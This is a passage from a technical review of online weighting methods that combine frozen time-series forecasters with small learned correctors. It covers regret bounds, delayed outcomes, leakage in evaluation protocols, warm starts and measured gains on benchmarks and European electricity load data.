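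The temperature also limits how far ORCA can move from even weights. A weight of 0.9 requires a difference of 0.22 between the smoothed errors. On the exchange-rate data, the foundation models' MSE is about 0.003, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.06. If ORCA computes the weights from errors on that scale, they stay between about 0.35 and 0.65 for a typical series, even if one of the two forecasts is perfect. Dai and colleagues found that changing the temperature and the smoothing factor made little difference to the results.

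ECHO, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from OneNet's), computes three weights from different samples of past forecasts. The long view covers the accumulated record, the short view uses a sparse selection of recent forecasts, and the recent view samples the latest ones more densely. The final weight is an average of the three in fixed proportions, whereas ELF learns the proportions. Because the proportions are fixed, the combination cannot get stuck on a slow rule, but it also cannot drop one. For example, if the long view used plain exponential weighting and made up a third of the average, it would keep about a third of the final weight on expert 1 for nearly 50 rounds after the switch.

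ECHO's weights divide the forecast between two correctors, one based on recent errors and the other on past analogues, with no separate weight for the frozen forecast. If both corrections are harmful, ECHO can shift weight to the less harmful one, but it cannot return to the original forecast as ELF and ORCA can.

OneNet is older than these systems and has no frozen forecaster. It combines two neural networks that keep training on the incoming data. One network forecasts each series from its own past, and the other models relations between series. Exponential weighting gives each network a long-term weight. A small additional network takes the latest weighted forecasts and the true values and produces a short-term weight. OneNet adds the two weights and rescales the sums.

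The short-term network trains directly on the error of the combined forecast, so unlike a window, it can learn how strongly to respond to a recent miss. It also adds parameters that must be estimated from noisy outcomes. OneNet assumes that the true values for the whole horizon are available before the next round, but a real system that issues a 48-step forecast at every step would not have them all by then.

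### Rules that tune themselves

All of these systems use a learning rate fixed in advance. Other rules set it from the data, and two of them are common in weather and electricity forecasting.

**MLpol**, which Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven proposed in 2014, calculates how much lower the total loss would have been with each expert alone than with the combination. Experts that would have done worse receive no weight. Each of the others receives weight in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its own learning rate. That rate falls as the squared differences between the expert's losses and the combination's accumulate, so an erratic expert needs a larger advantage to get the same weight. The user has nothing to tune. Dhanuka and colleagues mention an earlier study that applied MLpol and exponential weighting to temperature forecasts over France.

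**Bernstein online aggregation** keeps the exponential form but also uses excess losses. An expert's excess loss *x* in a round is its loss minus the weighted average of all experts' losses, and the rule multiplies the expert's weight by exp(−*η* *x* (1 + *η* *x*)). The squared term penalizes experts whose excess losses vary a lot. Each expert again has its own learning rate *η*, which adapts to the data.

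With the gradient trick, the regret of Bernstein aggregation against a fixed mixture grows roughly with

√(sum over all rounds of (gradient × (expert's forecast − combined forecast))²),

averaged over the experts in the mixture. The plain bound depends on the largest possible loss, whereas this one depends on the differences that actually occurred. If they are typically 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, the square root is about 3, compared with about 32 if they are typically 1. Experts that mostly agree, or a combination that is mostly right, therefore make the guarantee much stronger. This suits a corrector that makes small changes to a good forecast.

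Pfitzner and colleagues also explain why such rules respond slowly. An expert whose forecasts are close to the combined forecast has a small excess loss, so the rule tends to keep the current weights. The learning rates also favour experts with a good long-term record. Their earlier study weighted 11 temperature forecasts at 33 French weather stations. The deliberately low and high forecasts, such as the 10% quantile of a set of simulations, soon had weights close to zero, although they could have helped during a badly predicted cold spell.

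They used these biased experts only when a separate model, built from decision trees, predicted that they were likely to help. At other times such an expert is "asleep". The rule then treats it as if it had issued the combined forecast, so its excess loss is zero and it is not penalized while out of use. This gave a lower root mean squared error and fewer large errors than ordinary Bernstein aggregation.

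### Mixing probability distributions

Many forecasters issue a probability distribution instead of a single number. Averaging distributions is different from averaging their centres. If one forecast puts the load near 50 GW and the other near 56 GW, averaging the distributions with equal weights gives a forecast with two peaks, while averaging the centres gives 53 GW.

AdaWeather combines distributions, and its loss is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative probability curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. For a single-number forecast, the score is the absolute error. A mixture of distributions can score much better than every forecast in it, so Dhanuka and colleagues wanted a guarantee against the best fixed mixture.

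They reach it without gradients. Their algorithm draws many random sets of weights, treats each resulting mixture as an expert, and applies a form of exponential weighting to the mixtures' total losses. The output is not an ordinary weighted average of the distributions, but a formula designed to keep the regret small. With *N* forecasters and outcomes between *a* and *b*, the regret is at most

(*b* − *a*)(*N* − 1)/2 × ln *T* + a constant.

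For two forecasters and a range of 1, this limit rises by 1.2 between 100 and 1,000 rounds, while the square-root bound against the best single expert rises by 12.7. The proof assumes that the algorithm uses every possible mixture, which a finite random sample only approximates.

Dhanuka and colleagues tested the method on temperature forecasts for India up to three days ahead. They first trained a neural network on forecasts from 2019 to 2022 to learn where and when each weather model does well. They then froze the network and added it to the weather models as another expert, and the online rule set its weight. They report better scores than existing methods.

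### A replay of the rules

Kim and colleagues replayed the same stored forecasts with fixed-share and Bernstein aggregation to check whether a more elaborate rule would have improved their results. Each rule had the same experts and the same warm start, meaning that its initial weights came from running the rule on earlier held-out data.

| Rule | Average difference from plain exponential weighting on the benchmarks |
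|---|---|
| Fixed-share, share of 1/*T* | 0.05 percentage points |
| Bernstein aggregation | 0.15 percentage points |
| Fixed-share, share of 1% | 1.41 percentage points worse |

The first two differences are too small to interpret, because the replay's loss calculations were off by 0.52 points on average. In the worst pairing of dataset and frozen forecaster, plain exponential weighting still improved the MSE by 0.17%, while Bernstein aggregation left it unchanged.

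The 1% share performed poorly because the differences between the experts are small. With Kim and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, an expert with a 5% lower MSE gains 0.005 per round in the exponent. Redistributing 1% of the weight every round mostly cancels that gain, so in a two-expert version the worse expert would keep about 38% of the weight indefinitely. With a share of 1/*T* and 10,000 rounds, it would keep about 1%. A 1% share did little harm in the steady example above because the better expert gained 0.1 per round in the exponent there, 20 times as much.

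The replay is a weak test of how well the rules follow changes. Kim and colleagues computed the losses from each rule's average weights over the whole stream, so the losses don't show whether a rule moved its weights at the right moment. The replay does compare the average weights themselves, which were mostly similar across the three well-tuned rules on these benchmarks.

On the electricity load forecasts, Bernstein aggregation matched plain exponential weighting when outcomes arrived within the day, but did worse when they arrived 30 days later. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its self-tuned learning rates, which made it rely heavily on the latest available evidence even after that evidence was out of date.

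## Outcomes that arrive late

Regret bounds normally assume that each expert's loss is available before the system issues the next forecast. A system that issues a 96-step forecast at every step has to wait 96 steps for each loss, and it issues 95 more forecasts in the meantime. This delay weakens the theoretical guarantee and can put weight on the wrong expert. Ignoring the delay in tests has also misled researchers, because it lets a model train on values it is about to predict.

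### Every loss is at least one horizon old

The timeline below follows one forecast with a horizon of 96.

| Step | Status of the forecast issued at step 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system issues it for steps 1 to 96 |
| 24 | 24 true values are in, 72 are missing |
| 95 | One true value is missing |
| 96 | All true values are in, and the system computes the loss and updates the weights |

The system first uses the updated weights at step 96, to forecast steps 97 to 192. The new loss uses true values up to the present but a forecast made 96 steps earlier, and the online learner may have changed since it made that forecast.

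In calendar time, 96 steps is one day for readings taken every 15 minutes, four days for hourly data, and more than three months for daily exchange rates. The learner's training examples arrive late by the same amount.

Updating in batches adds to the delay. ORCA trains its adapter once per horizon, so with a horizon of 96, the newest training example is up to 191 steps old. ELF updates every 200 steps, so at the same horizon its newest example is up to 295 steps old if the learner uses only completed forecasts. Lee and colleagues found that more frequent updates generally made ELF more accurate on two transformer datasets, but Kim and colleagues found that processing the stream in batches changed the MSE by less than 0.05%.

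### Scoring part of a forecast

The system could score the first 24 steps of the forecast as soon as they have passed. But a forecaster that does well one day ahead may do badly four days ahead, so early scores can favour the wrong expert for the later steps.

TAFAS uses such partial outcomes, and so does PETSA, a 2025 method by Medeiros and colleagues that also leaves the forecaster frozen and adjusts its inputs and outputs with small trainable modules. To test how much PETSA depends on partial outcomes, Kim and colleagues switched off the updates that use them and left the rest of its code unchanged. With DLinear as the frozen forecaster, PETSA's reduction in MSE on the exchange-rate data fell from 19.9% to 3.3%.

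Kim and colleagues regard partial outcomes as a legitimate choice wherever they are available, so the larger gain was not necessarily an error. But it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Comparing a method that uses partial outcomes with one that waits for complete outcomes measures both the value of the earlier data and the quality of the methods.

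### The regret bound with a delay

When outcomes arrive after a fixed delay, exponential weighting keeps a bound of the same form, but with the length of the stream multiplied by roughly the delay. Kim and colleagues cite Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) and Joulani and colleagues (2013) for this result.

A simple construction shows where this factor comes from. Suppose the system keeps *H* separate sets of weights and uses them in rotation. With *H* = 96, the first set handles the forecasts issued at steps 0, 96, 192 and so on. The outcome of the forecast from step 0 is complete by step 96, just in time for that set's next turn, so each set works without any delay. But each one handles only *T*/*H* of the *T* rounds. Adding up the *H* separate bounds gives

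regret ≤ *H* × *L*_max × √((*T*/2*H*) × ln *K*) = *L*_max × √((*HT*/2) × ln *K*),

which is √*H* times the bound without a delay.

For two experts, 1,000 rounds and losses up to 1, a delay of 96 rounds raises the limit from 18.6 to about 182, or from 0.019 to 0.18 per round. The limit per round depends only on *T*/*H*, the number of non-overlapping forecasts that fit into the stream, so 1,000 rounds with this delay give the same guarantee per round as about ten rounds without it. Lowering the limit per round to 0.019 again would take 96,000 rounds, or 11 years of hourly data.

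The daily load forecasts largely avoid this problem. Each provisional outcome arrives at about the time of the next forecast, so the delay is one round, as the original bound assumes.

### Tests that leak future values

Before 2025, many studies of online forecasting avoided the delay by moving the forecast into the past. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, illustrate this with a model that takes five values as input and predicts four:

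| | Older protocol | Leakage-free protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Input at step 10 | Steps 3 to 7 | Steps 6 to 10 |
| Forecast | Steps 8 to 11 | Steps 11 to 14 |
| Still unknown at step 10 | Step 11 only | All four steps |
| Earliest scoring | Step 11 | Step 14 |

In the older protocol, the true value for step 11 arrives one step after the forecast. The researchers score the forecast and then train the model on steps 8 to 11. The model's next forecast covers steps 9 to 12, so it has already trained on three of the four values it must predict. With a horizon of 48, it has already trained on 47 of the 48.

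Suppose the series jumps to a higher level at step 9. Training on steps 8 to 11 raises the model's predictions, so its next forecast shows the higher level from step 9 onward. In the test, the model appears to have predicted the jump, although the jump happened before the model issued that forecast.

Adaptive weights benefit in the same way. The expert that fitted steps 8 to 11 best will usually fit steps 9 to 12 well too, so weights based on its latest loss look more responsive than they could be in practice. The two protocols are the same only when the horizon is one step.

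### OneNet without the leak

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that OneNet, their weighted combination of two online neural networks, had an average MSE over four datasets that was 53.1% lower than that of the best earlier method. Lau and colleagues list OneNet among the methods tested under the older protocol.

One dataset also accounts for much of the headline figure. At a horizon of 48, OneNet's MSE on household electricity was 2.2, compared with 7.0 for FSNet, an earlier network designed for fast online updates. Both models had MSEs below 1 on the other three datasets, so electricity dominates a plain average.

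Lau and colleagues reran earlier online training methods with the true values delayed until the whole horizon had passed. They did not rerun OneNet with its own training method, but they tested its architecture without any updates and with updates from their new method, DSOF. The table shows their MSEs for ETTh2 at a horizon of 48 alongside those Zhang and colleagues reported under the older protocol.

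| Model | Older protocol | No leak: never updated | No leak: delayed updates | No leak: DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneNet | 0.61 | 9.79 | not tested | 4.04 |
| FSNet | 0.85 | 23.41 | 5.36 | 5.32 |
| PatchTST | 2.72 | 6.57 | 5.72 | 4.47 |
| DLinear | 6.91 | 3.39 | 6.25 | 3.08 |

The two groups trained their models separately, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little, but the changes here are large. Under the older protocol, DLinear's MSE was eight times FSNet's. With delayed updates, FSNet, PatchTST and DLinear all have MSEs between 5.4 and 6.3. The leak seems to have helped most the models that could adapt quickly, which would explain why it hardly affected DLinear, a simple linear model.

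OneNet kept part of its advantage. With DSOF's updates for both models, its MSE on ETTh2 was 24% below FSNet's, compared with 28% under the older protocol. On electricity, its lead shrank from 69% to 15%. It had the lowest error of the seven models on three of the six datasets at this horizon. But on ETTh2 its error was now higher than DLinear's, whereas under the older protocol it had been less than a tenth of DLinear's. The original claim of a 50% improvement therefore has little support when the values being forecast are unknown, but the architecture is still competitive.

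Without the leak, online training can also make forecasts worse. DLinear's error on ETTh2 was almost twice as high with delayed updates as with no updates. *Act Now* (2024) gives a similar warning and attributes the problem to a shortage of completed training examples.

### Learning while the outcome is incomplete

To make up for this shortage, DSOF adds a small network that predicts the main model's error, and trains both models on a store of recent completed examples. After each new observation, it also trains the small network on a provisional target consisting of the new true value followed by the main model's predictions for the remaining steps. Later steps count for less because those predictions are less reliable.

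Most of the benefit comes from the completed examples. With DLinear as the main model, on electricity data at a horizon of 48, the MSE was 26.8 without updates, 30.7 with provisional targets alone, 6.4 with completed examples alone, and 6.2 with both. Partial outcomes added little here, unlike in the exchange-rate test of PETSA.

DSOF normally updates the main model too, but Lau and colleagues also tried leaving it frozen. With FSNet as the main model, on ETTh2 at the same horizon, updating only the small network reduced the MSE from 19.3 to 9.0, while updating both reduced it to 5.2. On electricity, updating only the small network reduced the error from 485 to 411, while updating both reduced it to 6.5. FSNet had trained on only the first fifth of each dataset, and its initial forecasts were too poor for the small network to fix alone. A foundation model's forecasts should need much less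 correction.

Another method, PROCEED, makes use of inputs, which arrive without delay. As *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes, it compares the current input with the input of the latest completed example and adjusts the model according to the difference. This can reveal a change in the series before the full outcome of any forecast made after the change is known, but it can't reveal whether the change has made the forecasts worse.

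### What ELF and ORCA allow

ORCA follows the strict rule. For a forecast issued at step *t*, Dai and colleagues withhold the true values from training until step *t* + *H*, when the whole horizon has passed.

ELF's protocol is less clear, at least in the first version of the paper. Lee and colleagues update ELF every 200 steps, using "the newest 200 data points", and compute its losses from 200 successive forecasts. They do not say whether a forecast's horizon must have ended before its loss is used. If the 200 forecasts are those whose horizons have ended since the last update, there is no leak. If they are the 200 issued since then, scoring them all would require future values, because about half would still be incomplete at a horizon of 96 and all of them would be at a horizon of 336.

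Lee and colleagues describe evaluating earlier forecasts against the values that later occur, which suggests they meant completed forecasts. If there were a leak, its effect on ELF's linear model would fade, because the model gives equal importance to all past windows. After 10,000 steps, the newest 200 are only 2% of its training data. A leak would affect the fast weight more, because that weight depends on just five losses.

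### The cost of starting from equal weights

A rule cannot learn from the stream until the first forecast is complete, however quickly it reacts, so until then the combination depends entirely on its starting weights. Kim and colleagues show how much this can harm accuracy on the exchange-rate data. Their frozen forecaster is PatchTST, and the only other expert is their online corrector, which raises the MSE by 65% when used alone.

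The corrector starts with half of the weight and keeps it for the first 96 forecasts. Once losses arrive, the system quickly reduces that weight to zero, by the 144th to 156th forecast depending on the run. The MSE over the whole stream is still 5.8% higher than the frozen forecaster's.

The warm start moves this learning period to earlier data. Before the stream begins, the system runs the same weighting rule, with the same delay, on a slice of held-out data. The slice contains *H* + 200 forecasts, or 296 in this case, and the correctors do not train on any of them. The final weights from this run become the starting weights for the real stream. On the exchange-rate data, the corrector then starts with almost no weight, so the combination matches the frozen forecaster from the first forecast and the 5.8% loss disappears.

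ELF and ORCA start with all the weight on the frozen forecaster while their learners gather data, and doing the same here would also have avoided the loss. A warm start lets a good corrector help immediately, but the held-out data may favour a corrector that does badly later, and the system cannot detect this until another full horizon has passed.

### An expert that changes too fast

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues added PETSA's module as a fourth expert, updating it only from completed outcomes. With three experts, the combination had improved on the frozen forecaster, DLinear, by at least 0.30% on all seven datasets. With the fourth expert, its MSE was as much as 1.22% higher than DLinear's, and on ETTh2 it did worse than all four of its experts.

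They trace this to the delay. The system weights the module by the losses of forecasts from 96 steps ago, but the module has kept training since then, so the weight reflects the accuracy of an earlier version.

The effect resembles the earlier example of a weight that always changes one season late. If the module's accuracy rises and falls over about the length of the delay, the combination can give it a high weight mainly when its forecasts are poor.

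The combination's excess loss on ETTh2 is consistent with the regret bound, which allows far more excess loss at a delay of 96.

To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues reduced the module's learning rate by a factor of ten. The module became more accurate on its own and no longer harmed the combination. After another tenfold reduction, any harm to the combination was still small. They chose these rates after seeing the test results, so the experiment supports their explanation but does not show which rates others should use.

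Poor accuracy alone does not cause the problem. On household electricity, the module was much less accurate than the two correctors, yet adding it only reduced the combination's improvement from 2.48% to 2.47%.

**An expert must therefore change little during the time it takes to score its forecasts.** Kim and colleagues limit how often their online corrector trains, but this is only a rough safeguard, because a single large step can change a model more than many small ones. The safe limit on the learning rate for PETSA's module is between the published rate and a tenth of it.

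By this standard, ELF's linear model should become safer over time, since each new batch makes up a smaller share of its training data. ORCA limits the change in its adapter by training it partly to match the previous version's predictions. Neither paper measures how much the learner changes over one horizon.

### Too little history for a warm start

A longer horizon requires a longer warm-start slice, which leaves less held-out data for fitting the online corrector. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem on the exchange-rate data with DLinear as the frozen forecaster:

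| Horizon | Forecasts in the warm-start slice | Forecasts left for fitting | Corrector's starting weight | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 296 | 303 | 0 in all five runs | Better than the frozen forecaster |
| 192 | 392 | 120 | Above 0.96 in four of five runs | 23.0% worse |
| 336 | 536 needed, 425 available | none | – | Not possible |

At a horizon of 192, the online corrector did well on the warm-start slice and badly on the real stream. The slice's 392 forecasts overlapped so heavily that they covered only about three separate horizons, which is little evidence for such a lopsided weight.

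The weighting rule corrected the mistake by moving the corrector's weight to zero within the first quarter of the stream, but the first 192 forecasts had already used the wrong weights. Those forecasts accounted for most of the excess error in the run that Kim and colleagues examined in detail. In the one run where the warm start did not favour the corrector, the combination did no worse than the frozen forecaster.

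More data for fitting does not remove the risk entirely. Tests on the load data added a fourth expert, a correction based on the average of the last 200 errors. This correction changes slowly, so it meets the condition on speed. For Denmark, it had done well on the warm-start slice and began with 60% of the weight. On the real stream, however, it raised the MSE by 23% when used alone. Its average weight over the stream was only 0.4%, but the first few forecasts were bad enough to leave the combination 5% worse than the grid operator's forecast. When outcomes arrived 30 days late, adding the same expert left Belgium's forecast 16% worse, while the three-expert version improved it by 6.5%.

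Kim and colleagues therefore require at least *H* completed forecasts to fit the corrector, plus the *H* + 200 for the warm start. In their exchange-rate tests, 120 forecasts were too few at a horizon of 192 and 303 were enough at a horizon of 96, so the exact minimum is uncertain. A publication delay also lengthens the warm-start slice. If load figures arrived 90 days late, it would take up 291 of the 297 held-out days, leaving almost nothing for the corrector.

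The stream must also be long enough to learn the weights. A standard benchmark of weekly influenza-like illness has 966 observations, or about 18 years. This was too short for all 12 configurations that Kim and colleagues tried. Even the configuration that needed the least data would have required 1,358 weeks, or 26 years.

Shortening the warm-start slice did not help, since the resulting weights never beat equal starting weights and were worse by up to 1.75 percentage points. The split left only 98 to 146 forecasts for scoring. A simple corrector, fitted on held-out data and never updated, beat the adaptive combination in all 50 comparisons on this series, by up to 5.46 points.

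## How large the measured gains are

On standard benchmarks, attaching a small learner to a frozen forecaster usually lowers the error by a few percent. Much larger gains occur mostly where the frozen forecaster suited the data poorly. In the table, negative changes are improvements. The ELF results come from Lee and colleagues, the ORCA results from Dai and colleagues, and the ECHO results from Zhang and colleagues. The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues, who combined a frozen forecaster with a static corrector and an online one.

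| | Measure | Cases | Average change | Largest gain | Weakest case | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF | MASE | 129 | −9% | −52% | −0.1% | 0 |
| ORCA | MSE | 40 | −6.3% | −21.2% | +3.3% | 4 |
| ECHO | MSE | 45 | −9.3% | −34% | −0.3% | 0 |
| Three experts, benchmarks | MSE | 28 | −4.0% | −11.5% | +0.15% | 3 |
| Three experts, electricity load | MSE | 7 | −13.7% | −57.3% | −0.1% | 0 |

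The percentages are not directly comparable because MSE squares the errors and MASE does not. If every error shrinks by 3%, MASE falls by 3% but MSE falls by about 6%. On the same scale, ELF's average gain is roughly three times ORCA's, although the reported percentages differ by a factor of only one and a half. The choice of frozen models probably explains much of why ELF's gain is larger.

### Gains on foundation models

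Lee and colleagues ran ELF with Chronos, Moirai, TTM, TimesFM and VisionTS, a forecaster built on a model pretrained on photographs. They used nine datasets and horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps. MASE fell in all 129 cases, by a median of about 7%, but the gains varied widely. It fell 1.3% for TTM on ETTh1 at a horizon of 96 (from 1.081 to 1.067) and 29% for Moirai on ETTm1 at a horizon of 30 (from 1.078 to 0.767).

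The other results for ETTm1 at that horizon help explain the difference:

| MASE | TTM | TimesFM | Chronos | VisionTS | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.891 | 1.021 | 1.078 |
| With ELF | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.767 |

Moirai's error is 34% higher than TTM's without ELF, but all five models score within about 2% of each other once ELF is added. On this dataset, the size of the gain mostly reflects how far behind the frozen model was. A Moirai user could have gotten most of the 29% gain by switching to TTM, without using an online learner. Adding ELF to TTM lowers the error by another 6%. The scores do not converge on road traffic, where they still range from 0.644 to 0.822 with ELF at the same horizon.

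Dai and colleagues tested ORCA on five newer models (Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and Sundial), using eight datasets and the same three horizons. They scored only the last fifth of each dataset. ORCA lowered MSE, averaged over the horizons, in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for Moirai 2.0 on weather, and the worst result was for Sundial on ETTh1, where MSE rose by 3.3%.

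Averaging over horizons hides some failures. When each horizon is counted separately, MSE rose in 12 of the 120 combinations. The largest increase, 5.3% for Chronos-2 on exchange rates, is calculated from MSEs rounded to 0.0019 and 0.0020, so the true increase could be between zero and about 11%. The largest increase that rounding does not obscure is 4.0%, for Sundial on ETTh1 at a horizon of 30.

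ORCA's figures also depend on how Dai and colleagues scaled the errors. They measured each error in its original units and then divided by a single number for the whole dataset. For the weather dataset, this means adding squared errors in temperature, humidity and air pressure, so the variables with the largest numerical errors dominate the total. The average gain on weather, 11.5%, is the highest of the eight datasets, but it may come mainly from a few variables. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by standardizing each series first, as did Kim and colleagues.

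At a horizon of 64, ECHO lowered the MSE in all 45 combinations of five foundation models and nine datasets. The reduction in mean MSE across the nine datasets ranged from 5.6% for Sundial to 14.4% for Chronos-Bolt. Datasets with large errors count for more in this mean, and two of them, solar power and a road-traffic dataset, account for two-thirds of Chronos-Bolt's improvement.

The gains look smaller in mean absolute error, which rose in seven of the 45 combinations. For Chronos-2 on solar power, for example, MSE fell by about 1% while absolute error rose by 6%. In a separate test of TimesFM 2.5 at horizons from 96 to 720, ECHO lowered the MSE in 34 of 36 cases. At a horizon of 720, the average MSE fell by 8.5%, but the average absolute error fell by only 0.6%. If all errors had shrunk by the same proportion, the absolute error would have fallen by about 4%. ECHO therefore seems to reduce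 the largest errors and do little for ordinary ones, which is useful only if large errors are especially harmful.

### ELF on a newer model

Dai and colleagues included ELF in their comparison as one of two existing methods designed for forecasters that return only forecasts. They adapted most of the other methods from designs that need access to the model itself. Their main argument against ELF is that a parallel forecaster adds little when the frozen model is consistently better.

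Lee and colleagues' own results give this some support. On road traffic at a horizon of 30, ELF improved the two most accurate frozen models, Chronos and Moirai, by 2% and 4%, and the weaker TTM and VisionTS by 8% and 15%. But a corrector can also have difficulty improving an accurate frozen model. ORCA did the most harm on ETTh1, where Sundial's MSE was about 10% lower than that of the next best frozen model.

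Zhang and colleagues ran ELF with its original settings on TimesFM 2.5, at a horizon of 64. The changes below are relative to the frozen model:

| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | −3.7% | −3.9% | −1.4% | −1.4% | +14% | −1.5% |
| Mean absolute error | −0.5% | −0.3% | −0.3% | 0% | +9% | 0% |

ELF had improved every case in earlier tests, but it did not do so here. It made forecasts clearly worse on exchange rates, which Lee and colleagues had not used. On the other five datasets, the improvement in absolute error almost disappeared. With the original TimesFM, ELF had reduced MASE, which is also based on absolute error, by 9% to 10% on ETTm1. The horizon and the scored portion of the data also differ, so the newer model may not explain the whole change. But the result is consistent with the expectation that a small learner can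 add less to a better frozen forecaster.

### How much the adaptive weights contribute

An improvement over the frozen forecaster can come from the learner, the weights, or both. ORCA kept about 80% of its gain when Dai and colleagues removed the adaptive weights and always applied the full correction, so most of the gain came from a correction that was right on average. The weights added the remaining 20% or so, but part of that may come from applying less than the full correction, which a well-chosen fixed weight would also do.

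Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison. They combined ECHO's two correctors with adaptive weights and with fixed weights chosen on earlier data. The adaptive weights lowered the average MSE by a further 0.8%, both for TimesFM 2.5 and for Chronos-2. Exchange rates account for most of this advantage with TimesFM 2.5 and for all of it with Chronos-2:

| MSE | TimesFM 2.5: fixed | TimesFM 2.5: adaptive | Chronos-2: fixed | Chronos-2: adaptive |
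|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Average of the other five datasets | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.227 |

In ECHO's test with TimesFM 2.5, adaptive weights mainly protected against a bad corrector. The linear corrector alone made the exchange-rate forecasts worse, and the adaptive weights could shift away from it once its losses came in. On the other datasets, both correctors were reasonable, and weighting them by recent performance improved the forecasts very little, if at all.

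Combining the two correctors helped regardless of how the weights were set. On TimesFM 2.5, the linear corrector alone lowered the average MSE over nine datasets by about 3%, and the corrector based on past analogues lowered it by about 4%. Together they lowered it by 6.6%, nearly the sum of the two. The analogue-based corrector does not learn online, so a large part of ECHO's gain does not come from online learning.

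Kim and colleagues' benchmark study separates the parts most clearly. They used seven datasets, a horizon of 96 and four frozen forecasters. Two of the forecasters, DLinear and PatchTST, are neural networks that they first trained on each dataset. The other two are the foundation models Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.5. The researchers repeated each of the 28 pairings of dataset and forecaster five times.

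| | Average change in MSE | Worst pairing | Pairings improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static corrector alone | −2.2% | −0.1% | 28 of 28 |
| Frozen forecaster and online corrector | −2.4% | +0.5% | 21 of 28 |
| Frozen forecaster and both correctors | −4.0% | +0.15% | 25 of 28 |

The second row is the simplest form of the method, a frozen forecaster averaged with one online learner. On average it did about as well as the static corrector, which needs no updates or weights, but it was less reliable. A ranking test over the 28 pairings found no significant differences among the three methods, although all three beat the frozen forecaster.

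Using both correctors helped because they worked well on different datasets. On ETTm2 with Chronos-Bolt, the static corrector lowered the MSE by 0.7%, while the three-expert combination lowered it by 11.5%, the largest gain in the study. On exchange rates with PatchTST, the online corrector alone raised the MSE by 65%, but the combination lowered it by 7.1% because the adaptive weighting gave nearly all the weight to the static corrector.

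The worst case of +0.15% was measured under one set of design choices. Kim and colleagues reserved 10% of the held-out data to decide when to stop training the correctors. Reserving 20% turned a 4.4% gain for TimesFM 2.5 on exchange rates into a 0.56% loss, while reserving 5% removed every loss among the foundation models. Even with the original settings, the worst single run was 0.46% worse than the frozen forecaster.

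With DLinear as the frozen forecaster, the combination lowered the MSE by 3.9% on average, compared with 3.6% for PETSA and 1.7% for TAFAS, two grey-box methods. The combination lowered the MSE on all seven datasets, while at worst PETSA raised it by 2.9% and TAFAS by 7.3%. But PETSA and TAFAS each beat the combination on three datasets, and seven datasets are too few to establish a ranking.

### Electricity load in seven zones

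The load forecasts are a more realistic test because grid operators published the frozen forecasts for actual use. The next table shows the change in MSE for each zone, measured against the provisional load figures. It lists the zones from the most to the least accurate published forecast, and the last column gives the average weight that the three-expert combination gave the published forecast.

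| Zone | Static corrector alone | Online corrector alone | Published forecast and online corrector | All three experts | Weight on the published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | 0.0% | −0.5% | 0.64 |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | 0.0% | −10.1% | 0.09 |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | 0.0% | −0.3% | 0.49 |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | 0.0% | −0.1% | 0.55 |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −0.1% | −2.4% | 0.22 |
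| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −12.8% | −25.0% | 0.00 |
| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −57.5% | −57.3% | 0.00 |

Hungary and Germany account for most of the 13.7% average improvement. The median improvement is 2.4%, about the same as on the benchmarks. In Belgium and Denmark, the improvement is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

Combining only the published forecast and the online corrector made a clear difference in Hungary and Germany and almost none elsewhere. Italy's 10% gain came almost entirely from the static corrector. But the weights prevented serious harm, since applying the online corrector without them would have raised the MSE in five of the seven zones and nearly doubled it in Denmark.

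Kim and colleagues excluded the Netherlands because the published forecast contained absurd values on five days, all of them years before the test period. When they later added the zone as a check, the combination improved the forecast there by 15%. This suggests that excluding it did not inflate the results.

### What predicts a large gain

**A weak frozen forecaster** is the clearest predictor. ORCA's results on ETTm1 follow the accuracy of the frozen models exactly:

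| | Sundial | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 | Moirai 2.0 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE of the frozen model | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Change with ORCA | −4.2% | −7.2% | −7.9% | −14.7% | −16.2% |

The pattern is similar on the other datasets. On six of the eight, the least accurate frozen model gained the most. No model was weak on every dataset. Sundial was the most accurate of the five on ETTm1 and gained little there, but it was the least accurate on exchange rates and gained the most. The gain depends on how well a model fits the particular series, and its position on a public leaderboard may be a poor guide to that.

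Training the frozen forecaster on the series beforehand also leaves less error for the online learner to correct. Kim and colleagues' combination improved the two foundation models by 4.7% on average and the two networks trained on each dataset by 3.2%. On ETTm1, the average gains were 6.9% for the foundation models and 1.3% for the trained networks.

**A stable error pattern** also matters, because a forecast can be accurate overall and still repeat the same error. Italy's published load forecast was the second most accurate of the seven, yet the static corrector lowered its MSE by 10% by correcting regular errors. Portugal and Germany had almost equally accurate forecasts, but the combination's gain was ten times larger in Germany than in Portugal. Across the seven zones, less accurate published forecasts tended to receive less weight (rank correlation −0.75), but with so few zones this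 could be chance (p = 0.066).

Before installing a corrector, an operator could check whether past errors are correlated over time. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kazmi and Tao that found strong correlation in the errors of published load, wind and solar forecasts from all 16 European countries examined. Such correlation is encouraging but does not guarantee a gain. In Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, DLinear's errors were correlated over time even on ETTh2, where the combination improved DLinear's forecasts by only 0.7%.

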